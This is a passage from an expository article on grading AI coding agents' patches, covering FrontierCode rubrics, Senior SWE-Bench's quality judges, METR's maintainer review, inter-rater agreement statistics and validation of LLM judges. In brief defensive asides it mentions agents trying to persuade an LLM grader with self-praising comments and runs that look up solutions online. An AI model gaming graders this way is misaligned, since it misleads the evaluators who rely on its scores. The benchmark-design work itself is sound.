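Such limits catch patches that are hard to review because they rewrite unrelated files. But they can also rule out approaches that the prompt left open. For the date bug, a cap of 30 lines would fail every agent that replaced all the project's date handling, and nearly every agent that wrote a parser by hand. If the broad fix is as acceptable as the narrow one, the designer can collect several valid patches and set the cap above the largest. If only the narrow fix is acceptable, the designer should say so in the prompt or the contribution guide.

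### The LOG_WARNING blocker

The example task that Lu and colleagues publish comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The prompt requires the agent to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the codebase. The function must always print to standard error, the output channel for diagnostic messages, and add the prefix "warning:".

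One blocker requires the code to send all the lines of a multi-line warning through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but Opus's patch scores zero.

Lu and colleagues' reason is that a later change could break Opus's version, because its code assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always write to the same place. If the maintainers later decided to save warnings in a file, they would edit `LOG_WARNING()`, and the first line of each long warning would go to the file while the rest still appeared on the screen. Preventing such problems is a major reason to have one function for warnings.

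One objection is that this blocker enforces one person's preference. Nobody has asked for a log file, and there may never be one. Lu and colleagues explain the reason for the blocker without quoting the maintainer, and they don't report whether other maintainers would also refuse the patch. Many would probably ask for a small edit and then merge it.

The agent does have some indication of this, though, because the prompt includes an instruction to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the new function, and the later lines of a warning are still part of the warning. Opus followed a narrower reading of the next instruction, which is to use the function wherever a message starts with "warning:". A careful engineer could have worked out what the maintainer wanted, so it seems fair to mark the patch down. A score of zero is harder to justify, because an agent would get the same score for leaving half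 the warnings unchanged.

A designer could replace part of this argument with a test. The harness could swap in a version of `LOG_WARNING()` that writes to a file, run the program and check that the file contains the whole warning. Opus's patch would fail for a visible reason. A patch that builds the whole message before passing it to the function would succeed, even though it looks different from the maintainer's version. Someone would still have to decide that this future change is worth preparing for, but the result wouldn't depend on anyone's taste in C++.

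The designer would then have to decide whether the test should be a blocker. The simplest way is to show Opus's patch to several maintainers and ask whether they would merge it, request an edit or reject it. If most would only request an edit, an ordinary criterion with a high weight reflects their judgement better than a blocker.

### How Cognition checks its rubrics

People usually discover a faulty test by inspecting a patch that it graded incorrectly. Lu and colleagues found rubrics harder to correct, because two patches can both work and still deserve different scores. They therefore compare groups of solutions to the same task and check that the rubric scores the better ones higher.

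The maintainer first writes down a reason for each criterion. Then, as with tests, the maintainer tries to get a good score with bad work and also submits a valid solution that differs from the reference. With a rubric, the bad work should include attempts to persuade the language model that grades it. For example, a comment claiming that the code follows all the project's conventions shouldn't raise the score.

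Next, the maintainer writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0% and 100%. This would reveal that no solution can score 30% under the rubric for the date bug, which the maintainer could fix by moving weight from the blockers to the other criteria. It also helps the maintainer notice when several criteria reward the same thing, because the middle solutions will then get similar scores.

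The same person writes the four solutions and the rubric, so the scores will tend to come out in the order that person expects. The rubric would be more convincing if an engineer who hadn't seen it ranked the solutions in the same order. A random ranking would match that order only 1 time in 24.

The last stage is review. An experienced contributor leads each small team of task writers and goes through several rounds of changes with them. A Cognition researcher then reviews the task together with the writer and the team leader. Any reviewer can send a task back, and most tasks go through several revisions.

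These steps should catch vague criteria and loopholes. They are less likely to catch a clear criterion that other maintainers would dispute, because the reviewers' job is to help one maintainer express a standard. Most projects probably had only one such maintainer, since a little over 20 developers covered 36 projects.

### FrontierCode's scores and their limits

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on FrontierCode. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. On the 50 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

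The three sets overlap, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. If Opus scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100, it must have averaged about 55% on the 50 tasks in the middle. By the same arithmetic, it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50. These averages are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each score at the model's best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets. The same model's headline score can therefore be 13% or 52%, depending on which set is used.

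Those scores are now out of date, and Cognition has changed the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 reports scores only for the 100 hardest tasks and the full set of 150. It also gives zero to any run that uses the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contains the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, adds tasks from more projects, including security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change on average 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its grading criteria are more demanding.

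The table gives Cognition's scores for six models on both versions. The version 1.1 scores presumably cover the 100 hardest tasks, the set that Epoch AI charts.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

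The difference between scores on two versions of the benchmark is not a valid measure of progress. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, about 20 points above the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 scored in June, but the rules about internet use had changed in between. Similarly, lower scores on Cognition's version 2.0 don't mean that any of the six models got worse at programming.

Comparing the order of the models within each version is safer. Opus 5.5 and Astra lead on both versions. SWE-2 drops from third to last, but only three points separated the bottom four models on version 1.1, so a few tasks could have changed their order. The gap between the top two and the rest is much wider on version 2.0. The larger tasks, the new types of work and the stricter criteria could each have widened it, and the totals don't show which did.

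Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't count how many failures come from blockers like the one for `LOG_WARNING()`. Epoch AI's chart isn't an independent check, since it uses Cognition's data.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin, one of the software agents the benchmark uses to run models. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Silas Alberti, a FrontierCode author, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. A company that chooses models for its own product has a good reason to want accurate rankings, but also a reason to publish a benchmark that shows its approach to code quality in a good light.

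The claimed 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro may cover only false acceptances or all wrong verdicts. By Datacurve's rough error rates for that benchmark, cutting only false acceptances would lower them from 8.5% to 1.6% but could leave false rejections at 24%. Cutting both would also lower false rejections to about 4.6%, which would be far more valuable for a benchmark meant to accept several designs.

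### A general standard of taste

Writing a separate rubric for every task takes a lot of effort. To avoid some of it, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) adds a general judge of code quality that works on any project. The benchmark's 100 tasks, half of them public, come from pull requests in 12 projects. The prompts read like messages from a colleague and leave many design choices open. In one task, the agent has to let an evaluation tool run jobs with several steps. The original author made the tool look for a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well.

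Snorkel AI requires a solution to pass six checks. Two of them test behaviour, one with tests written in advance and the other with tests that an AI agent adapts to each solution. The other four are a rubric for the task, a limit on bloat, a comparison with the project's usual practices, and a comparison with an expert's reference solution. Snorkel AI calls the share of attempts that pass the two behavioural checks the Basic Solve Rate, and the share that pass all six the Tasteful Solve Rate.

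Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 act as judges for the last two checks. They rate qualities such as the patch's size, fit with the project's style, choice of libraries and level of abstraction, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges rate each patch by the project's own norms, so a patch with undocumented functions shouldn't lose marks if most functions in the surrounding code are also undocumented.

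A patch passes if it scores above 2 out of 5, which Snorkel AI compares to getting better than a D. This low threshold makes sense when a task has several defensible solutions. If the reference solution to the date bug used `isoparse`, a judge might mark a patch slightly lower for using `fromisoformat` instead, but the patch would still pass unless the judges thought it was poor. A higher threshold would start to reward agents for resembling the reference.

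Many patches still fail, as the results for five models show. The last column is the Tasteful Solve Rate divided by the Basic Solve Rate.

| Model | Basic Solve Rate | Tasteful Solve Rate | Share of working solutions that pass the other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
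| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 solve almost the same share of tasks, but more of Opus 5.5's solutions pass the quality checks. A benchmark that ran only the behavioural tests would not have shown that difference. Terra's 74% is harder to interpret because Terra solves far fewer tasks. If those are mostly the easy ones, clean solutions to them may also be easier to write. A fair comparison of two models' taste would use only the tasks that both of them solved.

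These scores also change over time. In July, Snorkel AI reported a Tasteful Solve Rate of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5. The current leaderboard lists the same model at 34.7%, and Grok 4.5 has risen from 17.2% to 23.2%. Whatever the cause, these increases of about six points are larger than the gaps between many neighbouring models, so scores from different dates shouldn't go in the same table.

Snorkel AI also has a useful rule for deciding whether a test may check something the prompt doesn't mention. A test is fair if it checks behaviour the prompt asked for, a consistent practice in the codebase that affects how the software works, or a general practice with no defensible alternative. It would be fair to fail an agent for building a new login system for a single page when the project already had one, but not for naming a folder `phases`. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion is fair if the prompt's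 request to encapsulate all warnings covers the later lines. If it doesn't, the case for the criterion is weaker, because code that works today is at least a defensible alternative.

Some programmers reject grading taste at all. In matt_d's *Senior SWE-Bench* thread on the forum Hacker News, a user called 0xbadcafebee described tasteful solves as "codified cargo culting" and argued that programmers present their preferences as craftsmanship. This objection is reasonable for a criterion such as "craftsmanship", which two reviewers could interpret differently. It is less convincing for criteria that penalize bloat or ignoring an existing login system, because both create work for maintainers.

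Some measures don't use judges. Another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site, SlopCode Bench, computes how bloated and how verbose an agent's code is as the project develops. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra complete similar shares of the work under the strictest measure, 14.3% and 16.3%, but Sol's verbosity is 0.376 and Astra's is 0.158. These figures are reproducible, but they don't measure whether the extra code had a purpose, so a parser with careful error messages might score worse than a short one that crashes.

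### Comparing patches side by side

Reviewers can also compare two patches and say which they would prefer to merge. This preference grading needs no list of criteria or weights. It may also be easier for reviewers, because they don't have to decide whether a patch deserves 3 or 4 out of 5. The designer should first remove patches that don't work, or reviewers may prefer attractive code that fails.

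A common way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent a strength, and assumes that:

chance that reviewers prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose reviewers prefer agent A's patches to agent B's in 75 of 100 comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's strength is then three times B's. If they prefer B to agent C in two-thirds of comparisons, B's strength is twice C's, so A's is six times C's. The model predicts that reviewers will prefer A to C about 86% of the time (6 ÷ 7).

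The designer can check this prediction by having reviewers compare A and C. If they prefer A only half the time, a single ranking doesn't describe their preferences. Perhaps they prefer A's patches to B's because A's are shorter, but choose between A and C based on how well the code handles errors. Asking reviewers to explain each choice would show this, and their reasons could later become rubric criteria.

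Preference grading works badly when the patches are equally good. If reviewers have to choose between two patches that differ only in the name of a helper function, their choices will look like evidence of a difference in quality. Allowing ties helps, and it also distinguishes ten reviewers who have no preference from ten who are split, with five strongly preferring each patch. Both cases come out as 50% if the designer only counts wins.

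Comparing agents with each other also gives only a relative result. An agent can win every comparison because its rivals are terrible, so a maintainer can't tell from the result whether its patches are good enough to merge. Senior SWE-Bench avoids this by comparing each patch with an expert's reference solution. But graders may then reward similarity to that solution, as in other benchmarks with a single reference. Comparing each patch with two or three different good solutions would reduce that risk.

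### How far to trust an LLM judge

Human reviewers are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of patches, so most of these benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work. The natural way to test a judge is to measure how often it agrees with engineers, but engineers often disagree with each other, which limits what that test can show.

*Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper on Google's research site, measured how well human raters agreed on a simpler question than design quality, whether a patch is valid. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.307, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If half the patches were valid, two raters would give the same verdict about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge that agreed with one rater on 65% of patches would then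 be doing as well as another person.

Agreement improved significantly when the raters shared a good rubric, and the paper's automated judge works in a similar way. A language model drafts a rubric with human involvement, and a model then applies it to many patches. This is encouraging for benchmarks like FrontierCode. But a shared rubric can also produce agreement by overriding the graders' own judgment. If it requires every line of a warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, all the graders will fail Opus's patch, including those who would otherwise have merged it.

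LLM judges also have biases. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports an "agreeableness bias", a tendency to accept work that is wrong. Judges decided whether feedback from 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs was valid. Taking a majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges were lenient. Counting feedback as invalid when at least 4 of the 14 judges objected reduced the error to 2.8%.

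Feedback on faulty programs differs from a pull request, so these error rates may not apply to design quality. But a lenient judge would narrow the gap between agents, as lenient tests do. If the judge accepted 95% of readable patches and 60% of unreadable ones, a 20-point gap between two agents' shares of readable patches would shrink to 7 points in their scores, and the agent with more unreadable patches would gain more.

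Averaging two judges' scores, as Senior SWE-Bench does, can have a similar effect. A patch that gets 1 out of 5 from one judge and 4 from the other averages 2.5 and passes, despite the first judge's very low score. Snorkel AI says it calibrated its thresholds against human reviewers, but its method summary doesn't give the rate of agreement between the judges and the reviewers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap between the Basic and Tasteful Solve Rates reflects differences in quality that an engineer would recognise.

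The benchmark's judges also come from two of the companies whose models it ranks. A judge might favour code that resembles its own, which would help newer models from the same family. The designer can test for this by adding a judge from a third company and checking whether the ranking changes. The designer can also show a judge two patches in both orders to see whether it prefers whichever comes first, and add useless comments to a patch to see whether it rewards length.

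Judges sometimes fail to give a usable answer. In AICET's study, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing. If the harness treats such an output on a blocker as a failure, a good patch scores zero, and if it treats it as a success, bad patches can get through. It is better to ask the judge again, and to send the patch to a person if the judge still gives no clear answer.

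## Handling disagreement among graders

When two maintainers grade the same patch differently, the patch still needs a score. One of them may have been careless, they may have different standards, or it may be reasonable either to merge the patch or to send it back. METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench patches is useful here because it measured how often maintainers reject work that their own projects had already merged.

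### METR's review by maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. The pull requests covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The AI-written ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

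The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and rated its progress towards a mergeable pull request on a scale from 0 to 100%.

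They accepted only 68% of the human pull requests. METR treats this human baseline as a measure of noise in the reviews and divides by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is therefore 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes SWE-bench's tests. On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. Those gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. So maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly three in five after adjustment.

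The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the strict standards are the project's or that maintainer's own.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Many rejections were for basic functional errors and not just style, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This makes the gap harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because two maintainers are more likely to agree about a bug than about whether code is too verbose. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic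 models.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 such patches from 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and even in a random sample, 1 error in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a rate above 3.7% wouldn't be surprising.

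The study has other limits, most of which METR lists itself. It covers part of one benchmark, with one agent setup, and its newest model dates from September 2025. Epoch AI did the runs before upgrading its agent software in February 2026, a change noted on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

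The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a review and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. Developers accept agents' work more readily in everyday practice. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou's study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and made any necessary fixes. About 81% of these were merged, and the rate was almost the same when several people took part. These developers could repair a patch before merging it and had often asked for the change themselves, so the result doesn't mean METR's maintainers were too strict. But it does suggest that disagreement about agents' work often goes unnoticed, since only one person looks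 at it.

### What the human baseline can and can't correct

The 68% comes from only 47 pull requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% (34 ÷ 0.81) to 62% (34 ÷ 0.55). METR states that its intervals leave out this uncertainty. The real range is probably wider, because the 47 verdicts came from four people and are not independent.

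The main finding is more reliable than any single model's score. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. It would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, far below what the sample supports.

A larger sample of human pull requests would narrow the interval, but dividing by the baseline also assumes that reviewers make the same mistakes with human and AI work. The observed acceptance rate is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, the formula used earlier for tests' errors, where p is now the share of patches that deserve merging, r the share of good patches that reviewers reject, and f the share of bad patches that they accept. Dividing this rate by 0.68 gives p only if f is zero and r is 0.32 for the agents' patches as well as human ones. The table shows what an observed rate of 34% would imply about p under other assumptions.

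| What reviewers do with agents' patches | Share that deserves merging |
|---|---|
| Reject 32% of good ones, accept no bad ones | 50% |
| Reject 32% of good ones, accept 10% of bad ones | 41% |
| Reject 50% of good ones, accept no bad ones | 68% |
| Reject 15% of good ones, accept no bad ones | 40% |

The errors may not match. The human patches had already been through review, so their authors had probably fixed the things that maintainers most often complain about. The reviewers may also have recognised some of these patches, which were already part of the project. METR acknowledges this risk and adds that AI-written code often has a recognisable style. Recognising either the patch or the style could change a reviewer's verdict.

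The baseline also can't be used to estimate f, because the projects had merged all 47 human patches. A designer could estimate f by including human pull requests that maintainers had rejected for good reasons. Having two maintainers review some of the agents' patches would show directly how noisy the verdicts on AI work are.

The 32% may not all be noise, because a project's standards may have risen since the original merge, or the first reviewer may have made a mistake. If some of the human patches really were bad, dividing by 0.68 makes the agents look better than they are.

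### Accepting a patch or rating its progress

An accept-or-reject verdict treats a patch with one badly named function the same as a patch that does nothing. METR's progress ratings distinguish the two. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human pull requests, but they rated about 85% of the full set at 80% progress or more, and the average rating was about 90%. So for at least 17 of every 100 human pull requests, reviewers requested changes to work they considered nearly ready. These cases make up more than half of the 32 rejections per 100.

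This suggests that maintainers disagree with past decisions mostly about the final details. METR also recalculated the agents' scores, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and its progress rating was above 80%. This reduced the unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from patches that the maintainers considered close to mergeable.

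Two maintainers who want exactly the same changes to a patch may give it progress ratings of 70% and 90%. A cutoff at 80% would then produce different verdicts only because their rating habits differ. The last 20% may also be the hardest part. If a date parser handles everything except time zones, adding them could take longer than all the rest.

A simple improvement is to give reviewers three options: merge as is, merge after a small edit, or reject. This separates near misses from outright rejections without asking reviewers to put a percentage on them. The designer can also ask how many minutes the edit would take, or have someone make it and record the time. METR suggests a similar study that would compare how long agents and humans take to reach a finished patch.

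### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Reviewers who accept most patches will often agree even if they pay no attention to the code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two maintainers each accept 70 of the same 100 patches.

| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 accepts | 55 | 15 |
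| Reviewer 1 rejects | 15 | 15 |

Suppose two graders each accept 70 of 100 patches. They both accept 55 and both reject 15, so they agree on 70%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 49% of patches (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. This is close to the Fleiss' kappa of 0.307 that the paper on Google's research site reports for human raters judging whether patches are valid. Fleiss' kappa works with more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing ratings.

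Kappa has no generally accepted pass mark. A popular scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", but its boundaries were chosen without evidence. Kappa also depends on what share of patches the reviewers accept. If two reviewers agree on 70% of patches, kappa is 0.40 when each accepts half of them and only 0.06 when each accepts 80%. A benchmark's kappa could therefore fall just because the agents improved and most of their patches are now good.

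Kappa also doesn't show how reviewers disagree. In the table, each reviewer accepts 15 patches that the other rejects, so they probably care about different things. If a lenient reviewer instead accepted 80 patches, and a strict one accepted 50 of those and no others, they would also agree on 70 patches, but all 30 disagreements would go the same way. Those two could probably settle most of their differences by agreeing on how good a patch has to be. The four counts are therefore worth publishing alongside kappa.

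METR collected only one maintainer verdict per patch, so nobody can calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, from its data. It had two reviewers for scikit-learn but randomly assigned each patch to one of them. This covered more patches for the same money, but it left unknown how often the two would have agreed.

### Three ways to credit an answer

A designer who knows how much experts disagree must still decide how to score the agent's choice. In the settings task, three of five engineers chose library A, which was already installed, two chose library B, and none wrote custom code. The table compares three rules for scoring an agent against these choices.

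| Rule | Library A | Library B | Custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority choice counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any choice made by an expert counts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit is proportional to support | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the last row, the credit for a choice is the number of engineers who made it divided by the number who made the most popular choice, so B gets 2 ÷ 3.

The majority rule suits a task where the task's rules allow only one correct choice and the engineers who missed it admit their mistake. When experts really disagree, a single vote can change an agent's score. If one engineer had switched from A to B, the agent that chose B would have scored 1 instead of 0.

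Accepting any expert's choice is much more stable, and it is the natural rule when several choices are equally good. But it also counts one engineer's mistake as a correct answer. If an engineer overlooked library A in the manifest and installed B, B would become acceptable for every agent. A larger panel makes this more likely, because adding engineers can only lengthen the list of accepted answers. The designer can ask the engineers to review each other's choices and drop any choice its author withdraws.

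Proportional credit is a compromise that divides each choice's votes by the votes for the most popular choice. If a panel of five engineers prefers A to B by 3 to 2, one engineer changing sides moves B's credit from 2/3 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1 as it would if only the majority choice earned credit. A choice that only one engineer made earns little. But this method treats popularity as a measure of quality. If engineers at large were evenly split between A and B, the less popular choice on a panel of five would get only about half credit on average, and on a panel of 15 about two-thirds. An agent would lose points for an equally popular choice because of who was on the panel.

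Proportional credit also doesn't account for whether the engineers would accept each other's choices. If all five would merge either patch, both patches should get full credit, however the votes split. A designer can instead ask the engineers which options they would accept and set each option's credit to the share who would accept it.

None of these rules should decide questions of fact. Five engineers who last read Python's documentation before version 3.11 might all wrongly say that `fromisoformat` can't read a timestamp ending in Z, but the designer can check by running it.

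### The script concordance test

Medical schools have used proportional credit for years in the script concordance test. The test assesses clinical reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). A question might describe a patient with abdominal pain, suggest appendicitis, and then add that the patient has no fever. The student marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much this new fact counts against or for the diagnosis.

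In a script concordance test, a panel of doctors answers the same questions as the students, and the panel's answers become the marking key. *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* describes one that 170 students took, with a panel of ten teachers and questions that had no single best response. Each answer's score is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common answer. If six of the ten panellists chose −1, three chose 0 and one chose −2, those answers would earn 1, 1/2 and 1/6 of a point.

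There is some evidence that the scores reflect training. In *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016) report average scores of 51.6% for pre-clinical students and 63.4% for clinical students. However, only 159 of the school's 550 students took part, and more advanced students would probably do better on almost any medical test.

More seriously, the key depends on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* compared three panels using the same answers from 985 students. With 20 people on each panel, the students' median score was 69.1 against a panel of residents, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. The students agreed most with the doctors closest to their own stage of training. The panels' scores agreed well overall, so the choice of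 panel may matter more for a fixed pass mark than for ranking students. A coding benchmark could have the same problem if junior engineers wrote the key and senior maintainers used the results.

The rating scale can also create disagreement. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that the five-point scale can mislead the panel, and cites a recommendation to use three points instead. Two doctors may agree that a fact weakens a diagnosis but differ over whether to write −1 or −2. The answer key then gives students partial credit for matching a doctor's habit in using the scale. The same problem can arise when graders rate a patch from 1 to 5, but not when they choose between two libraries.

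It isn't clear how to compare script concordance test scores with ordinary marks. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, note that the competing scoring methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, compared the test with short-answer questions, both marked out of 20. Students averaged 13.5 on the script concordance test and 11.4 on the short answers in cardiology, but 10.8 and 11.4 in gynaecology. A 12 on the test therefore doesn't mean the same as a 12 on an ordinary exam, and the direction of the difference varies by subject.

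Experts may not agree about the questions either. In *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*, seven reviewers rated 52 plastic surgery questions, and correlations between reviewers ranged from −0.22 to +0.38. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because all seven gave high ratings overall, and small differences can then dominate a correlation.

Agreeing with a panel isn't the same as being right. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, says that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion and not an external standard. Agreement is reasonable to measure where no better standard exists, but an agent gets zero for a solution nobody on the panel thought of, however good it is. A benchmark that uses proportional credit should let engineers review such answers and add them to the key.

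### Validating a judge when several ratings are reasonable

A maintainer grading a patch may believe that merging it and asking for a small edit are both reasonable, but the grading form allows only one answer. Designers often choose the LLM judge that best matches such answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead them to choose the wrong judge.

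Raters can make a forced choice, picking one option, or give a response set, marking every option that could reasonably apply. For example, two patches might each get 60% "merge" and 40% "reject" in a forced choice.

| What the reviewers believe | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only merging is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only rejecting is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
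| Forced-choice result | 60% merge | 60% merge |

If the undecided reviewers split evenly on patch 2, both patches receive the same votes, even though two in five reviewers consider patch 1 unacceptable and nobody thinks that of patch 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Under their model, researchers can recover the underlying response sets from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many sets of beliefs fit the same votes.

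This affects the choice of judge because models and people may answer differently when both options seem reasonable. A cautious judge might always answer "reject" in these cases, while maintainers answer "merge". They would appear to disagree strongly in a forced choice, even though they agree completely about which options are defensible. Another judge could match the maintainers' votes for the wrong reasons.

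Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare the judge and the humans option by option:

error for one patch = sum, over the options, of (judge's share − humans' share)².

Each share is the fraction of response sets that include the option, and the judge's shares come from sampling its answers several times. For patch 2, all the humans include "merge" and 80% include "reject". A judge that includes "merge" in 90% of its answers and "reject" in 70% has an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A judge that always marks only "merge" has an error of 0² + 0.8² = 0.64, even though it picks the majority answer every time.

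The researchers tested this approach on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version covered eight models. On its toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when they compared response sets.

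The main weakness of the evidence is that the datasets contained only forced choices by humans. Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human response sets by assuming how often someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. When this share was small, some methods that use forced choices did nearly as well, but a gap appeared at around 20% to 30%. Nobody has measured that share for maintainers reviewing patches, and none of the tasks involved code. The experiments therefore show that the usual method can pick a poor judge, but not how often it would do so for pull requests.

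Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option with a clear meaning where possible, such as "maybe" for single ratings or "tie" for comparisons. A benchmark of patches could offer "merge", "reject" and "either is defensible". If that isn't possible, reviewers can mark every verdict they consider reasonable, although this takes more thought and may cost more. A designer who already has thousands of forced choices can have reviewers rate a small sample both ways and use it to estimate the rest. In the experiments, rating 100 items both ways worked almost as well as collecting complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, comparing the judge's whole distribution of answers with the humans' is better than comparing the most common answers.

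*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging over a judge's possible ratings consistently worked better than taking the most likely one. If a judge rating a patch gives a 55% probability to a 4 and 45% to a 2, the average is 3.1, while the most likely rating is 4. The average reflects the judge's uncertainty but not the reason for it. The judge may be unable to tell whether the patch is good, or the patch may deserve a 4 by one reasonable standard and a 2 by another. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to ask the judge for every rating it considers reasonable.

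## Describing choices that cannot be marked right or wrong

Suppose engineers would merge a patch that adds any one of three date libraries. Every choice then earns full marks, so the marks can't distinguish one agent from another, even though one may read the project before choosing while another installs the same package everywhere. To describe these differences without calling any option an error, a designer can run the task many times and record what each agent picks, how consistent it is and what reasons it gives.

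### Counting the picks

Suppose a project needs a new package for handling dates, and experts would accept arrow, pendulum or dateutil. In 20 runs from the same starting point, the agent installs arrow 14 times, pendulum four times and dateutil twice. The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the proportion of runs that end in the most common choice:

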